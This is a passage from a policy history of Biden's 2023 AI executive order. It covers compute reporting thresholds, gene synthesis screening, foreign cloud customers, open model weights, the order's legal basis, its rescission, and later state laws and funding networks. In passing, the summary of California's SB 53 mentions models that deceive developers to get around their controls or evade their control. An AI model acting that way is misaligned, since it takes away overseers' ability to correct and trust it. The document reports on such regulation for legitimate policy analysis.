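*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute for the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, and that the leading clusters now have more than 100,000 chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 8-bit precision would have about twice the capacity at which the order required owners to report it. At a growth rate of 4.1 times a year, training compute increases fivefold in about 14 months, which is enough to go from GPT-4 to the order's training threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers have since passed that threshold.

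This supports an assumption that Anderljung and colleagues had listed among their main uncertainties, that the most capable models would still need resources only a few companies have. It also indicates that a fixed threshold covers more models as spending rises. Pistillo and colleagues note that only two models had exceeded 10^23 operations in 2017, while more than 200 had done so by the time of their article.

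But spending is poor evidence about danger. Developers evidently believed that more compute would get them better models, but that doesn't show that a model just above 10^26 operations is riskier than one just below. To find out, researchers would need to compare the training compute of many models with their results on tests for dangerous abilities. This has become harder for outsiders because, as Heim noted, companies now publish training compute less often. The reports required by Section 4.2 of the order could have helped the government make the comparison itself.

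## Provisions on gene synthesis, cloud customers and open model weights

Compute thresholds were a fairly new idea in 2023, but some of the other provisions in Section 4 added AI to existing policies. A federal advisory board recommended the order's main rule on synthetic DNA in 2006. The rules on cloud customers extended an order that President Trump signed on his last full day in office, in January 2021.

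### How companies check DNA orders

Biologists often buy custom-made DNA and RNA from commercial suppliers. Someone who wanted a dangerous virus could try to order its genes instead of stealing a sample. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, suppliers try to prevent this by comparing each requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking whether the customer looks suspicious. They then fill, delay or refuse the order.

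Short sequences are hard to check because they are more likely to match something dangerous by chance. In 2006, a Guardian reporter invented a company and ordered a piece of smallpox DNA to a house in London. The piece was 78 base pairs long, out of about 185,000 in the whole genome. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), a history by three RAND researchers, suppliers reportedly didn't screen pieces shorter than 100 base pairs at the time because they risked false alarms. Having experts examine possible matches was expensive, and it became harder to afford as the price of DNA fell.

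AI could make screening even harder. In a letter to the White House science office, Senator Ossoff (2026) cited research on AI tools that design new protein sequences imitating dangerous ones. A supplier that only looks for close matches to known sequences might miss them.

### Screening before chatbots

Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first companies to screen its DNA orders, agreed to test screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook reported making infectious poliovirus from published genetic data and commercially available DNA. One of them called the work a warning about terrorism. In 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed screening every order, licensing the machines that make DNA, and setting up a clearing house to investigate suspicious matches.

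In December 2006, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the federal government, recommended mandatory standards for screening gene synthesis orders and checking customers. It also wanted to tie federal funding to the use of suppliers that complied. An interagency group that began considering the problem in 2007 preferred voluntary guidelines, which would be easier to update and would not need a regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services therefore published voluntary guidance in 2010. Several suppliers had already formed a consortium and agreed on their own screening protocol.

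A published *Correction* to the RAND history dates the department's draft of its revised guidance to 29 April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. The final version came out 17 days before Biden signed the order, according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, an article for biosafety professionals. Some members of Congress were also interested in gene synthesis. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, list two Senate bills on the subject from a single week in July 2023, one with a Republican co-sponsor.

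None of this depended on fear of rogue AI. But in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, one of the House sponsors, Representative Anna Eshoo, had urged the White House science office to address biosecurity risks caused by AI. Concerns about AI and about synthetic DNA were already starting to merge, and some people shared both.

### What the order did about DNA

Section 4.4(b) gave the science office 180 days to write a framework for screening, including ways to test whether it worked. Agencies that fund life sciences research then had another 180 days to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The Commerce Department had to start working with industry on technical specifications, and the Department of Homeland Security had to develop a way of stress-testing suppliers' systems and report on the results every year.

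The funding condition was essentially what the advisory board had recommended almost 17 years earlier. Biden mainly added deadlines for the agencies to act on it.

AI appears mostly in the section's reasoning and in the studies it commissioned. The order says AI could substantially increase the risk that people misuse synthetic nucleic acids. Besides Homeland Security's evaluation of AI and weapons of mass destruction, Section 4.4(a) called for a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The study had to consider models trained on biological data, and whether training models on the government's own pathogen data could be dangerous. These tasks are better evidence of the AI risk community's influence than the screening rules, because the older proposals were about DNA suppliers and their customers.

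People worried that AI would help someone carry out a biological attack had a plausible argument in 2023 but little experimental evidence. Alstott wrote that AI was lowering the barriers to such an attack just as machines for making DNA were getting cheaper and more reliable. He thought that without safeguards, a lone actor would eventually be able to cause a pandemic that killed millions. Researchers could find out whether chatbots help novices only by comparing people who use them with people who don't, and RAND's experiment was still unfinished.

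A 2025 study had less alarming results, with chatbots failing to make novices better at laboratory work. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Recent stories*, RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio read the transcripts and found that the chatbots had often given incorrect advice. The study is weak evidence about newer models or people who already have laboratory training, but it suggests that Alstott's claims about the models of 2023 were too confident.

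Screening is useful whatever the results of such tests, because a supplier can refuse an order for smallpox genes whether or not a chatbot helped to write it. People with different views of the danger from AI could therefore agree on Section 4.4(b).

### The framework and its replacement

The science office published its framework on 29 April 2024. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the framework's two planned stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers to federally funded researchers would have to check sequences of 200 or more nucleotides (single units of DNA or RNA) against official lists of dangerous agents, and verify the customers behind flagged orders. From October 2026, they would have to check sequences as short as 50 nucleotides and look for sets of short orders that someone could assemble into a dangerous sequence. Alstott had also suggested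 a minimum of 50, but the drafters had other sources for such details, since the framework incorporated parts of the health department's guidance.

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that roughly three-quarters of American buyers of synthetic DNA receive federal funding. A condition on grants could therefore affect most of the market without a new law.

Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. On 5 May, nine days after the planned start of the gene synthesis screening framework's first stage, he told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. When Senator Ossoff wrote to the office in June 2026, more than 400 days after Trump's instruction, he still couldn't tell whether a new version existed.

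The replacement came on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes the new policy as stronger than the 2024 framework. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with NIST-verified software. The older framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that verified software has not authorised. Researchers can lose federal funding for up to five years for violations. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

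The policy still doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, and NIST has no guaranteed money for its new duties. Biosecurity experts noticed other gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that someone could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the DNA-making machines that laboratories already own, since the policy covers only new ones.

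### Foreign customers of cloud companies

Cloud companies rent out computing power, so a hacker abroad can attack American targets from a rented American machine. Trump tried to make this harder with Executive Order 13984 in January 2021. According to the law firm Steptoe, the order mainly required the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and keep records, and to consult other agencies on restricting foreigners who used these services for attacks. Trump's national security adviser, O'Brien (2021), said the order closed a longstanding security loophole.

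Section 4.2(c) of Biden's order relied on the same national emergency over foreign hacking, which President Obama had declared in 2015, and reused definitions from Trump's order. Section 4.2(d) continued the earlier work on identity checks by requiring the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make foreign resellers of American cloud services verify their customers and record details such as payment information and internet addresses. Officials could easily have written this part without any influence from the AI risk community.

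The new part required the department to propose a rule making cloud providers report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious hacking. Each report would identify the customer and disclose the training run. Foreign resellers would have to give the same information to the providers, who would pass it on to the government.

The limit to models useful for hacking had little effect at first. Until the department set its own technical conditions, a model counted if it needed more than 10^26 operations to train and the customer trained it on a cluster large enough to be reportable under Section 4.2(b). The rule would therefore have covered a foreign company training a huge model for medical research, but not one training a smaller model to break into banks. The drafters probably wanted mainly to know which foreigners were training very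 large models, and mentioned hacking because their emergency powers depended on it.

The emergency powers also help explain why the order didn't include the checks on American customers that Alstott had wanted. The interim test for foreign customers was narrower than the one for American developers. A company in the United States had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but a cloud provider didn't have to report a foreign customer who used that much computation on a smaller cluster over a longer period.

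The reports on foreign training runs resemble the customer checks that Alstott and Matheny had recommended. But national security officials had their own reason to watch these runs, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips under the 2022 export restrictions might still rent them. An official who dismissed the risk of rogue AI could still have wanted these reports. The Trump administration deserves most of the credit for the identity checks, while the AI risk community deserves some of the credit for the training reports, including their compute threshold.

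### Why open weights got a study

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't get them back. Alstott told the Senate that after publication "proliferation essentially cannot be stopped", and Anderljung and colleagues also worried about published weights.

Supporters of openness also had good arguments. Published weights let universities, nonprofits and small companies build on models they could not afford to train. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) also claims that open models benefit public safety, competition and American interests abroad. Meta had a commercial interest in openness because it was publishing the weights of its main models. It was also making voluntary safety commitments to the White House at the time.

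Section 4.6 acknowledged both sides' arguments about open model weights, citing "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", including the removal of a model's safeguards. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with recommendations.

The drafters probably had legal and political reasons for ordering a study of open model weights instead of restricting them. The Defense Production Act was poorly suited to banning publication, as it was to halting a product. A restriction would also have divided the companies whose cooperation the White House wanted, while a study let Biden acknowledge the problem without taking a side.

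The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments in February 2024 in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Officials considered restricting publication and simply accepting or promoting openness, but chose to monitor the models while preparing to respond. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024), from 30 July, says the government should watch for risks but not restrict the weights of systems then available.

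This was a clear but possibly temporary win for supporters of openness. NTIA kept restrictions on access as an option if later evidence justified them. It conceded that its report gave relatively little insight into future models and that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Developers' reports under Section 4.2 of the order could have helped, because officials would have learned about large models before anyone published the weights.

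The AI risk community probably deserves much of the credit for the order's attention to open model weights. Section 4.6 applied only to dual-use foundation models, which the order defined partly in that community's language. The community had much less influence on the conclusions of the resulting study, which recommended no restrictions on any existing model.

### The Energy Department's tests

The Energy Department is well placed to test chatbots' answers about nuclear weapons because it is responsible for America's arsenal and owns the laboratories that design it. An AI company can hire biologists to check its model's answers about viruses, but it can't easily check answers about nuclear weapons, because the people who know which ones are right are generally not allowed to say so. Government scientists with security clearances can check those answers without revealing secrets to the company.

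Section 4.1(b) gave the department 270 days to plan and start developing its tests, as far as its budget allowed. The tests had to cover nuclear, biological and chemical threats, weapons proliferation, critical infrastructure and energy security. The department also had to develop safeguards to reduce these dangers and use existing tools where it could.

This list mostly followed the department's existing responsibilities and did not include deception or loss of control. The order did say that the tests should be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI's abilities, meaning that they should still work for models somewhat better than those of 2023. AI risk researchers often thought ahead in this way, but so do nuclear war planners. The department's expertise explains most of this provision, although fear of dangerous AI may explain why the White House asked for the tests so soon.

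### What would probably have happened anyway

Screening of DNA orders would very likely have continued without the AI risk community. Health officials had revised their guidance, members of Congress had introduced bills, and large suppliers had been checking orders for years. Trump's later policy is further evidence, because his administration disliked both Biden's order and effective altruism but still ended up with stricter rules. He asked for them in an order on biological research, so the policy didn't depend on an AI order.

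But the idea of tying federal funding to screening had been available since 2006, and the government had not acted on it. Without the alarm about AI, it might have waited several more years, so the AI risk community's main effect on screening was probably to hasten it. AI was also part of the case for the 2026 policy. That June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) called for mandatory screening. Its signatories included life scientists, technologists and former White House officials, as well as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

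Identity checks for foreign cloud customers would almost certainly have remained on the government's agenda, since Trump had already ordered them. Officials might eventually have required reports on AI training to support the chip restrictions, though probably with a different threshold. The Energy Department would also have had good reason to test whether chatbots could reveal nuclear secrets, perhaps in a smaller programme that left biology to other agencies.

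The consultation on open weights is the provision least likely to have existed in 2023 without people worried about catastrophic misuse. Supporters of openness had no reason to ask the government to study whether to restrict it, though defence officials might have raised the subject later, once foreign militaries started using American models.

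## What became of the provisions after 2023

The order gave the Commerce Department until 28 January 2024 to start requiring reports on powerful models. The department met the deadline on 26 January, when its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning such models.

### The first reports

Officials made the reporting requirement sound broader than it was. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model". The requirement started at 10^26 operations, so most new language models fell outside it. White House adviser Ben Buchanan told reporters, according to the law firm Mintz (2024), that regulators wanted to know systems were safe before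 release and that companies had to "meet that bar", although the order contained no such bar.

A year after the signing, the Department of Commerce announced that developers had notified it of their red-teaming results and their plans to train powerful models. The Defense Production Act keeps this kind of information confidential, so outsiders don't know how many companies sent reports, or whether officials learned anything that the companies would not have told them voluntarily.

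### The rule that stayed a proposal

The survey was a single request, but the order called for reports "on an ongoing basis". In September 2024 the bureau therefore proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Any American company or individual planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations in the next six months would have to email the bureau, which would reply with questions. They would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. They would also have to notify the bureau every quarter, and continue for seven quarters after they had nothing left to report.

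Owners of large computing clusters would have the same duty. The bureau kept the order's capacity threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also told companies to ignore *sparsity*, a chip feature that skips some calculations and makes the advertised speed look higher. Neither the bureau nor the order specified a numerical precision. The bureau would survey models trained mainly on biological data separately.

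The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds and that the work would total 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, this comes to about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time, which is a trivial amount of work for any company that can afford the training run.

The rule's main strength was that it let the bureau ask about almost anything. The bureau had to cover the order's subjects, such as red-teaming and the security of model weights, but its questions "may not be limited to" them. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, argued that officials would learn through practice what to ask and how to interpret the answers, knowledge that any stricter system would need. He also pointed out that breaking the rule could bring civil or even criminal penalties, unlike breaking the companies'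 voluntary promises, which carried no penalty.

The Future of Life Institute supported the proposal, but in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* it asked the bureau to collect information on companies' existing safety and security measures as well as their new activities.

Bullock expected the Bureau of Industry and Security to adopt some version of its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), unless the next administration scrapped it. Biden left office without a final rule, and the Trump administration did not issue one. In February 2026, a tracker of federal regulations still listed the rule as a proposal.

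### Could the president demand these reports?

The critics' legal objection was that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to get things made. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, gave a House subcommittee three arguments. The Act lets a president boost defence production, but not supervise an industry indefinitely. The Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, which was already considering dozens of AI bills. Finally, the Act is for emergencies, and AI was not one, because it had been developing for decades and America was ahead.

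Many agreed with him. At the same hearing (House Oversight Committee, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024), subcommittee chairwoman Nancy Mace called this use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal" and cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order turned the Act "on its head". Mace also worried that a government list of the country's most valuable AI facilities would be useful to foreign hackers.

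The government relied on Section 705 of the Act, which lets the president demand information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" for administering it. Bullock thought this clearly gave the government enough authority. The Act defines national defence to include homeland security and critical infrastructure, and it does not forbid a continuing survey. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes far from arms production, such as getting natural gas to California during its 2000–01 energy crisis.

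Section 705 only covers information that helps the government use the rest of the Act, so the bureau had to connect the reports to defence production. It argued that makers of tanks, aircraft and surveillance equipment were starting to depend on AI, so the government had to know whether American companies were building enough powerful models and whether those models were reliable and hard to hack. The bureau raised the threat of adversaries using AI to develop weapons only in its last argument. These official reasons are a poor guide to the policy's origins, because a reader could easily conclude from them that it came from defence procurement officials.

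The reply is stronger than the objection on the wording of Section 705. Chilson was right that officials had mostly used it for one-off studies of an industry, but an unusual use of a broad power is not necessarily illegal. His argument about purpose was stronger. The order's drafters plainly cared more about the dangers of AI than about shortages of it, and a judge might have found the bureau's references to tanks somewhat self-serving. Some critics also overstated the burden. The attorneys general wrote that companies would have to conduct tests, but the order mainly required them to share results.

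No court settled the question. Bullock thought that probably only a company subject to the rule could sue, and the leading companies showed no interest in doing so. In their comments on the proposal, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted the bureau to ask standard questions and limit how it used the answers.

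The idea of applying the Act to AI predates Matheny's April 2023 testimony. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a 2021 paper by the former judge James Baker, called the Act one of the most important potential tools for governing AI. Baker discussed using Section 705 to get information from AI companies, and predicted "challenge and controversy" if a president tried it. Matheny was CSET's founding director and Buchanan had worked there, so either could have known the idea well. The paper makes it less likely that Matheny invented the mechanism in Section 4.2, but hardly weakens the case that the mechanism came from his circle.

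The Act returned to AI policy in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Forcing a company to provide a product goes much further than collecting reports, and Hegseth might have made the threat without Biden's example. But Chilson had warned that the order would set a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy on their own, and the threat makes his worry look more reasonable.

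### An institute missing from the order

The US AI Safety Institute, the most durable part of Biden's AI safety policy, was not in the executive order. Kamala Harris announced it in London on 1 November 2023, two days after the signing. The order had assigned testing guidelines to NIST, the standards agency, and the administration then put the institute inside NIST and gave it much of this work.

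By late 2024 the Commerce Department was describing the institute as the centre of the whole government's approach to testing advanced AI. The institute had also signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes as weaknesses that the agreements did not require the government to make its findings public and left out other leading developers.

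Paul Christiano, a member of the AI risk community who had founded the Alignment Research Center, was the institute's head of AI safety. His appointment is evidence that the community influenced how the government carried out its policy, and it is much clearer than any evidence in the order that the community influenced the drafting.

Trump's officials kept the institute, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from its name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented the change as a move away from regulation, though the centre continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also began studying foreign models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It now shares the work of testing with the National Security Agency, which Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 made the lead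 on classified testing.

### What the rescission ended

Trump revoked Biden's order, along with many others, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under it and to undo whatever hindered American leadership in AI. In a text that the Federal Register (2025) published that December, he called the order an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

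The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but the bureau still had the power to collect them because a 2012 Obama order had given it authority under the Defense Production Act. Trump could have told it to send out another survey immediately, but his administration chose to stop collecting the reports.

The cloud provisions also lost part of their legal basis. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that combined identity checks on foreign customers with reports on their AI training, and it had not finished the rule a year later. The revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the training reports, but Trump's 2021 order, which had first called for the identity checks, remained in force.

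Much of the other work survived because it was already complete or did not depend on the order. NIST's guidance was still available. The companies' agreements with the institute were voluntary, so there was nothing to repeal. The status of the rules on buying synthetic DNA became unclear, and they later returned in a stricter form. The reporting requirement, the provision that most clearly came from the AI risk community, was among the easiest to end because it depended on having a president who wanted the reports.

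### Did any model cross the line?

People sometimes dismiss the reporting duty on the grounds that no model exceeded 10^26 operations while the order was in force. This is probably true of released models. In September 2024 the bureau wrote that its threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The largest Llama 3.1 model, released that July, used 3.8 × 10^25 operations by Meta's own count, a little over a third of the threshold.

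The first well-known model above the threshold was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, four weeks after the rescission. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimates that training it took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. This outside estimate could be far off, but it would have to be more than four times too high for the model to fall below the threshold.

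Grok-3's training must have started while the order was still in force. On a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their 8-bit speed, the run would take

4.6 × 10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 5.8 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 67 days. Even with twice as many chips, it would take more than a month. Musk had in fact said in early January that the main training run was complete. If Epoch's estimate is roughly right, a model had therefore crossed the threshold before Trump revoked the order, though the public had not seen it yet.

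The claim is also wrong about the duty, which covered planned training as well as finished models. A company that intended in the summer of 2024 to train a model of this size was the kind the drafters meant to cover, and the Commerce Department says it received plans of this kind. The duty to report clusters did not depend on any model. The order did not specify a numerical precision, and within about a year of the signing this had become a real problem, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s could fall on either side of the reporting threshold depending on the precision used.

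It is unclear whether xAI reported Grok-3. The bureau surveyed only companies it had identified by January 2024, and the rule that would have covered later plans never took effect. On paper, the reporting duty was broad enough to cover the first models above the threshold, but the government may not have had a working system for learning about them.

### The number in later law

The 10^26 threshold has lasted longer than the order. In September 2024, Belfield called it a standard for extra scrutiny in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). In Biden's last week, his administration used it in an export rule that restricted the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the restrictions as the first American export controls on model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025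 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

States have been more faithful to the number.

| Law | Models covered | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Safety plans, ability to shut a model down, outside audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
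| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |

SB 1047 would have gone much further than Biden's order, since California's attorney general could have sued developers whose models caused disasters. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the bill would also have treated a covered model as a new one if somebody trained it further with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations.

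SB 53 applies its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its definition of catastrophic risk resembles Section 3(k) of the order. It covers models that help to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade the control of their developer or user. Developers must also report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. California can fine a company that ignores this requirement, whereas the clause about deception in Biden's order had almost no legal effect.

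New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's. Companies therefore face similar rules in two of the largest state economies.

The states might have chosen 10^26 without the order. An arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, and people in AI safety had been discussing the number before Biden used it. But the order probably made the number easier to adopt, even where the same advocates were asking for it. A state legislator defending an odd-looking figure in 2024 could point out that the federal government was already using it and that companies were already measuring their models against it.

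### Washington against the states

Congress has tried but so far failed to stop states from regulating AI. Senator Cruz, who had accused RAND of shaping Biden's order, introduced a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. The Senate dropped it from a budget bill in July, and Republicans failed to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill in December, according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*.

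Trump then signed his own order, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. But a president generally can't override state law by executive order, as LawAI points out in a commentary, and Trump did not claim that his order did. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later.

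Trump's order singled out only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which has more in common with the civil rights parts of Biden's order than with Section 4.2. California's and New York's laws are also at risk because they depend on disclosure, and Trump asked for a list of laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. He also wanted Congress to replace conflicting state laws with a national standard, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety but not for catastrophic risk.

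The same order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override the states' versions. The Republican president who issued the order wanted to spare AI companies from California's rules, but if the commission adopts a standard, they could again have to report to the federal government about their models.

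## How much relationships built before 2023 mattered

The reporting requirement may have begun partly because Biden's staff already knew people who wanted the reports. Jason Matheny, Jeff Alstott and Ben Buchanan had all worked in the Biden White House before ChatGPT came out. By the summer of 2023, Buchanan was the White House special adviser on AI, and Matheny and Alstott were at RAND, recommending rules much like those in Section 4.2. A new president later ended the requirement because he didn't want the reports.

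The importance of relationships built before 2023 is easy to overstate. Specialists in a narrow field mostly know each other, so almost any AI policy would have involved old colleagues inside and outside government. The relationships mattered only if the White House would have acted differently without them.

### Three careers

Matheny directed IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, before he founded CSET at Georgetown in January 2019. He also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. He joined the White House in March 2021, and CSET lists three titles he held there across the National Security Council and the science office. According to U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), he led White House policy on technology and national security. He left in June 2022 and took over RAND the next month.

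Alstott followed a similar path. Aspen Security Forum's *Jeff Alstott* describes him as an IARPA programme manager who worked on AI, biosecurity and forecasting. SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a conference biography, adds posts at the National Security Council and the science office, where he was Assistant Director for Technology Competition and Risks. He then became the founding director of RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy.

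Buchanan, an academic who wrote about cybersecurity and statecraft, was on CSET's founding team and later directed its CyberAI project. Matheny hired him into the White House to help with AI policy, according to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and reported on in April 2026. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month.

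Because of the reimbursement, taxpayers, not CSET's donors, ultimately paid for Buchanan's work under this arrangement. The documents also concern his first White House job, about two years before the order. The Examiner's article focuses on his part in restricting chip exports to China and doesn't connect him to any provision of the order.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the former judge James Baker beside Buchanan as a member of CSET's founding team. Baker later wrote the 2021 paper about using the Defense Production Act on AI companies, which makes it more plausible that Matheny got the idea from a colleague. But working at CSET didn't make people agree. Dewey Murdick, who was also on the founding team, was less worried about chatbots than Alstott was.

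### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy paid for much of this network. Some of the money came through Good Ventures, another foundation run by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launch, over five years |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million | General support, over three years |
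| January 2022 | Technology Policy Fellowship | $2.9 million | 15 fellows |
| Undated | Horizon Institute | $2.9 million | Seed funding |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Training programme and research fund |
| 2023 | Horizon Institute | $11.8 million | Support |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | At Matheny's discretion |

The three CSET grants add up to about $102 million. When Open Philanthropy made the first one, it wrote that policymakers would face growing demands for action as AI improved, and that good advice could then matter a great deal. It also worried that regulation would come too early and do harm, and listed this among the risks of creating CSET. This suggests that the grant was not part of a plan to bring about something like Section 4.2. But the grantees' views on regulation had clearly changed by 2023, and the foundation's may have too.

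Open Philanthropy also wrote in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left CSET. He left for the White House in March 2021, but five months later the foundation gave the centre $38.9 million, so by then its support evidently didn't depend on him alone.

CSET had funders other than Open Philanthropy. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million in November 2019 for the CyberAI project that Buchanan directed, and the foundation added $3 million in March 2022. Critics who portray Buchanan simply as Open Philanthropy's representative omit the Hewlett grants.

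The dates of the RAND gifts weaken the suggestion that Open Philanthropy bought the order. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* dates the first to April 2023, after Matheny had testified to the Senate in March. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates the second to October, the month Biden signed the order. The two gifts make up the $16 million that Senator Cruz complained about, but almost two-thirds of it came too late to pay for advice given over the summer. Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million in 2024, saying it was impressed by Matheny's record at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. A later gift of $6 million went to Alstott's centre.

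### Who was in place, and who worked on the order

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work in Washington. Its first class of fellows started in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks and two to the Senate. The other three went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Defense Department's policy office and the Department of Health and Human Services. Open Philanthropy had named the White House science office as a possible host, but none of the 15 went there. One fellow joined an equity project at the Center for Democracy & Technology, whose president met Kamala Harris in July 2023 as a civil rights advocate.

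The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a similar programme. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that it placed fellows in 15 congressional offices, nine of them Republican, and in the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House. The article does not date the White House placement, so that fellow may have arrived after the order was signed. Another fellow worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which ran the reporting survey, but researched export controls.

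Two weeks before Biden signed the order, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised a Politico report about more than a dozen fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy was paying. Each of Senator Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation had one of these fellows. Others were at the departments of Homeland Security, Defense and State, all of which had tasks under the order. But most of the article was about Congress, which didn't write the order.

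| People | In government before 2023? | Position at the signing | Evidence of work on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | Yes | President of RAND | Recommended similar rules in public; RAND denies he helped craft it |
| Alstott | Yes | RAND | Reports that he and colleagues sent drafts |
| Buchanan | Yes | White House special adviser on AI | His job, and his detailed public account of it |
| Three agency fellows | Yes, from summer 2022 | Unclear | None |
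| Horizon's agency and White House fellows | Unclear | Unclear | None |
| Paul Christiano | No evidence | Not yet at the AI Safety Institute | None; he helped carry out the policy later |

GovAI, the research centre behind *Frontier AI Regulation*, says its alumni, affiliates and staff include people who have worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office. That statement doesn't include their names or when they served. For now, the case that relationships built before 2023 shaped the order depends on three people, of whom only Buchanan was in government when Biden signed it.

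### What the ties could have done

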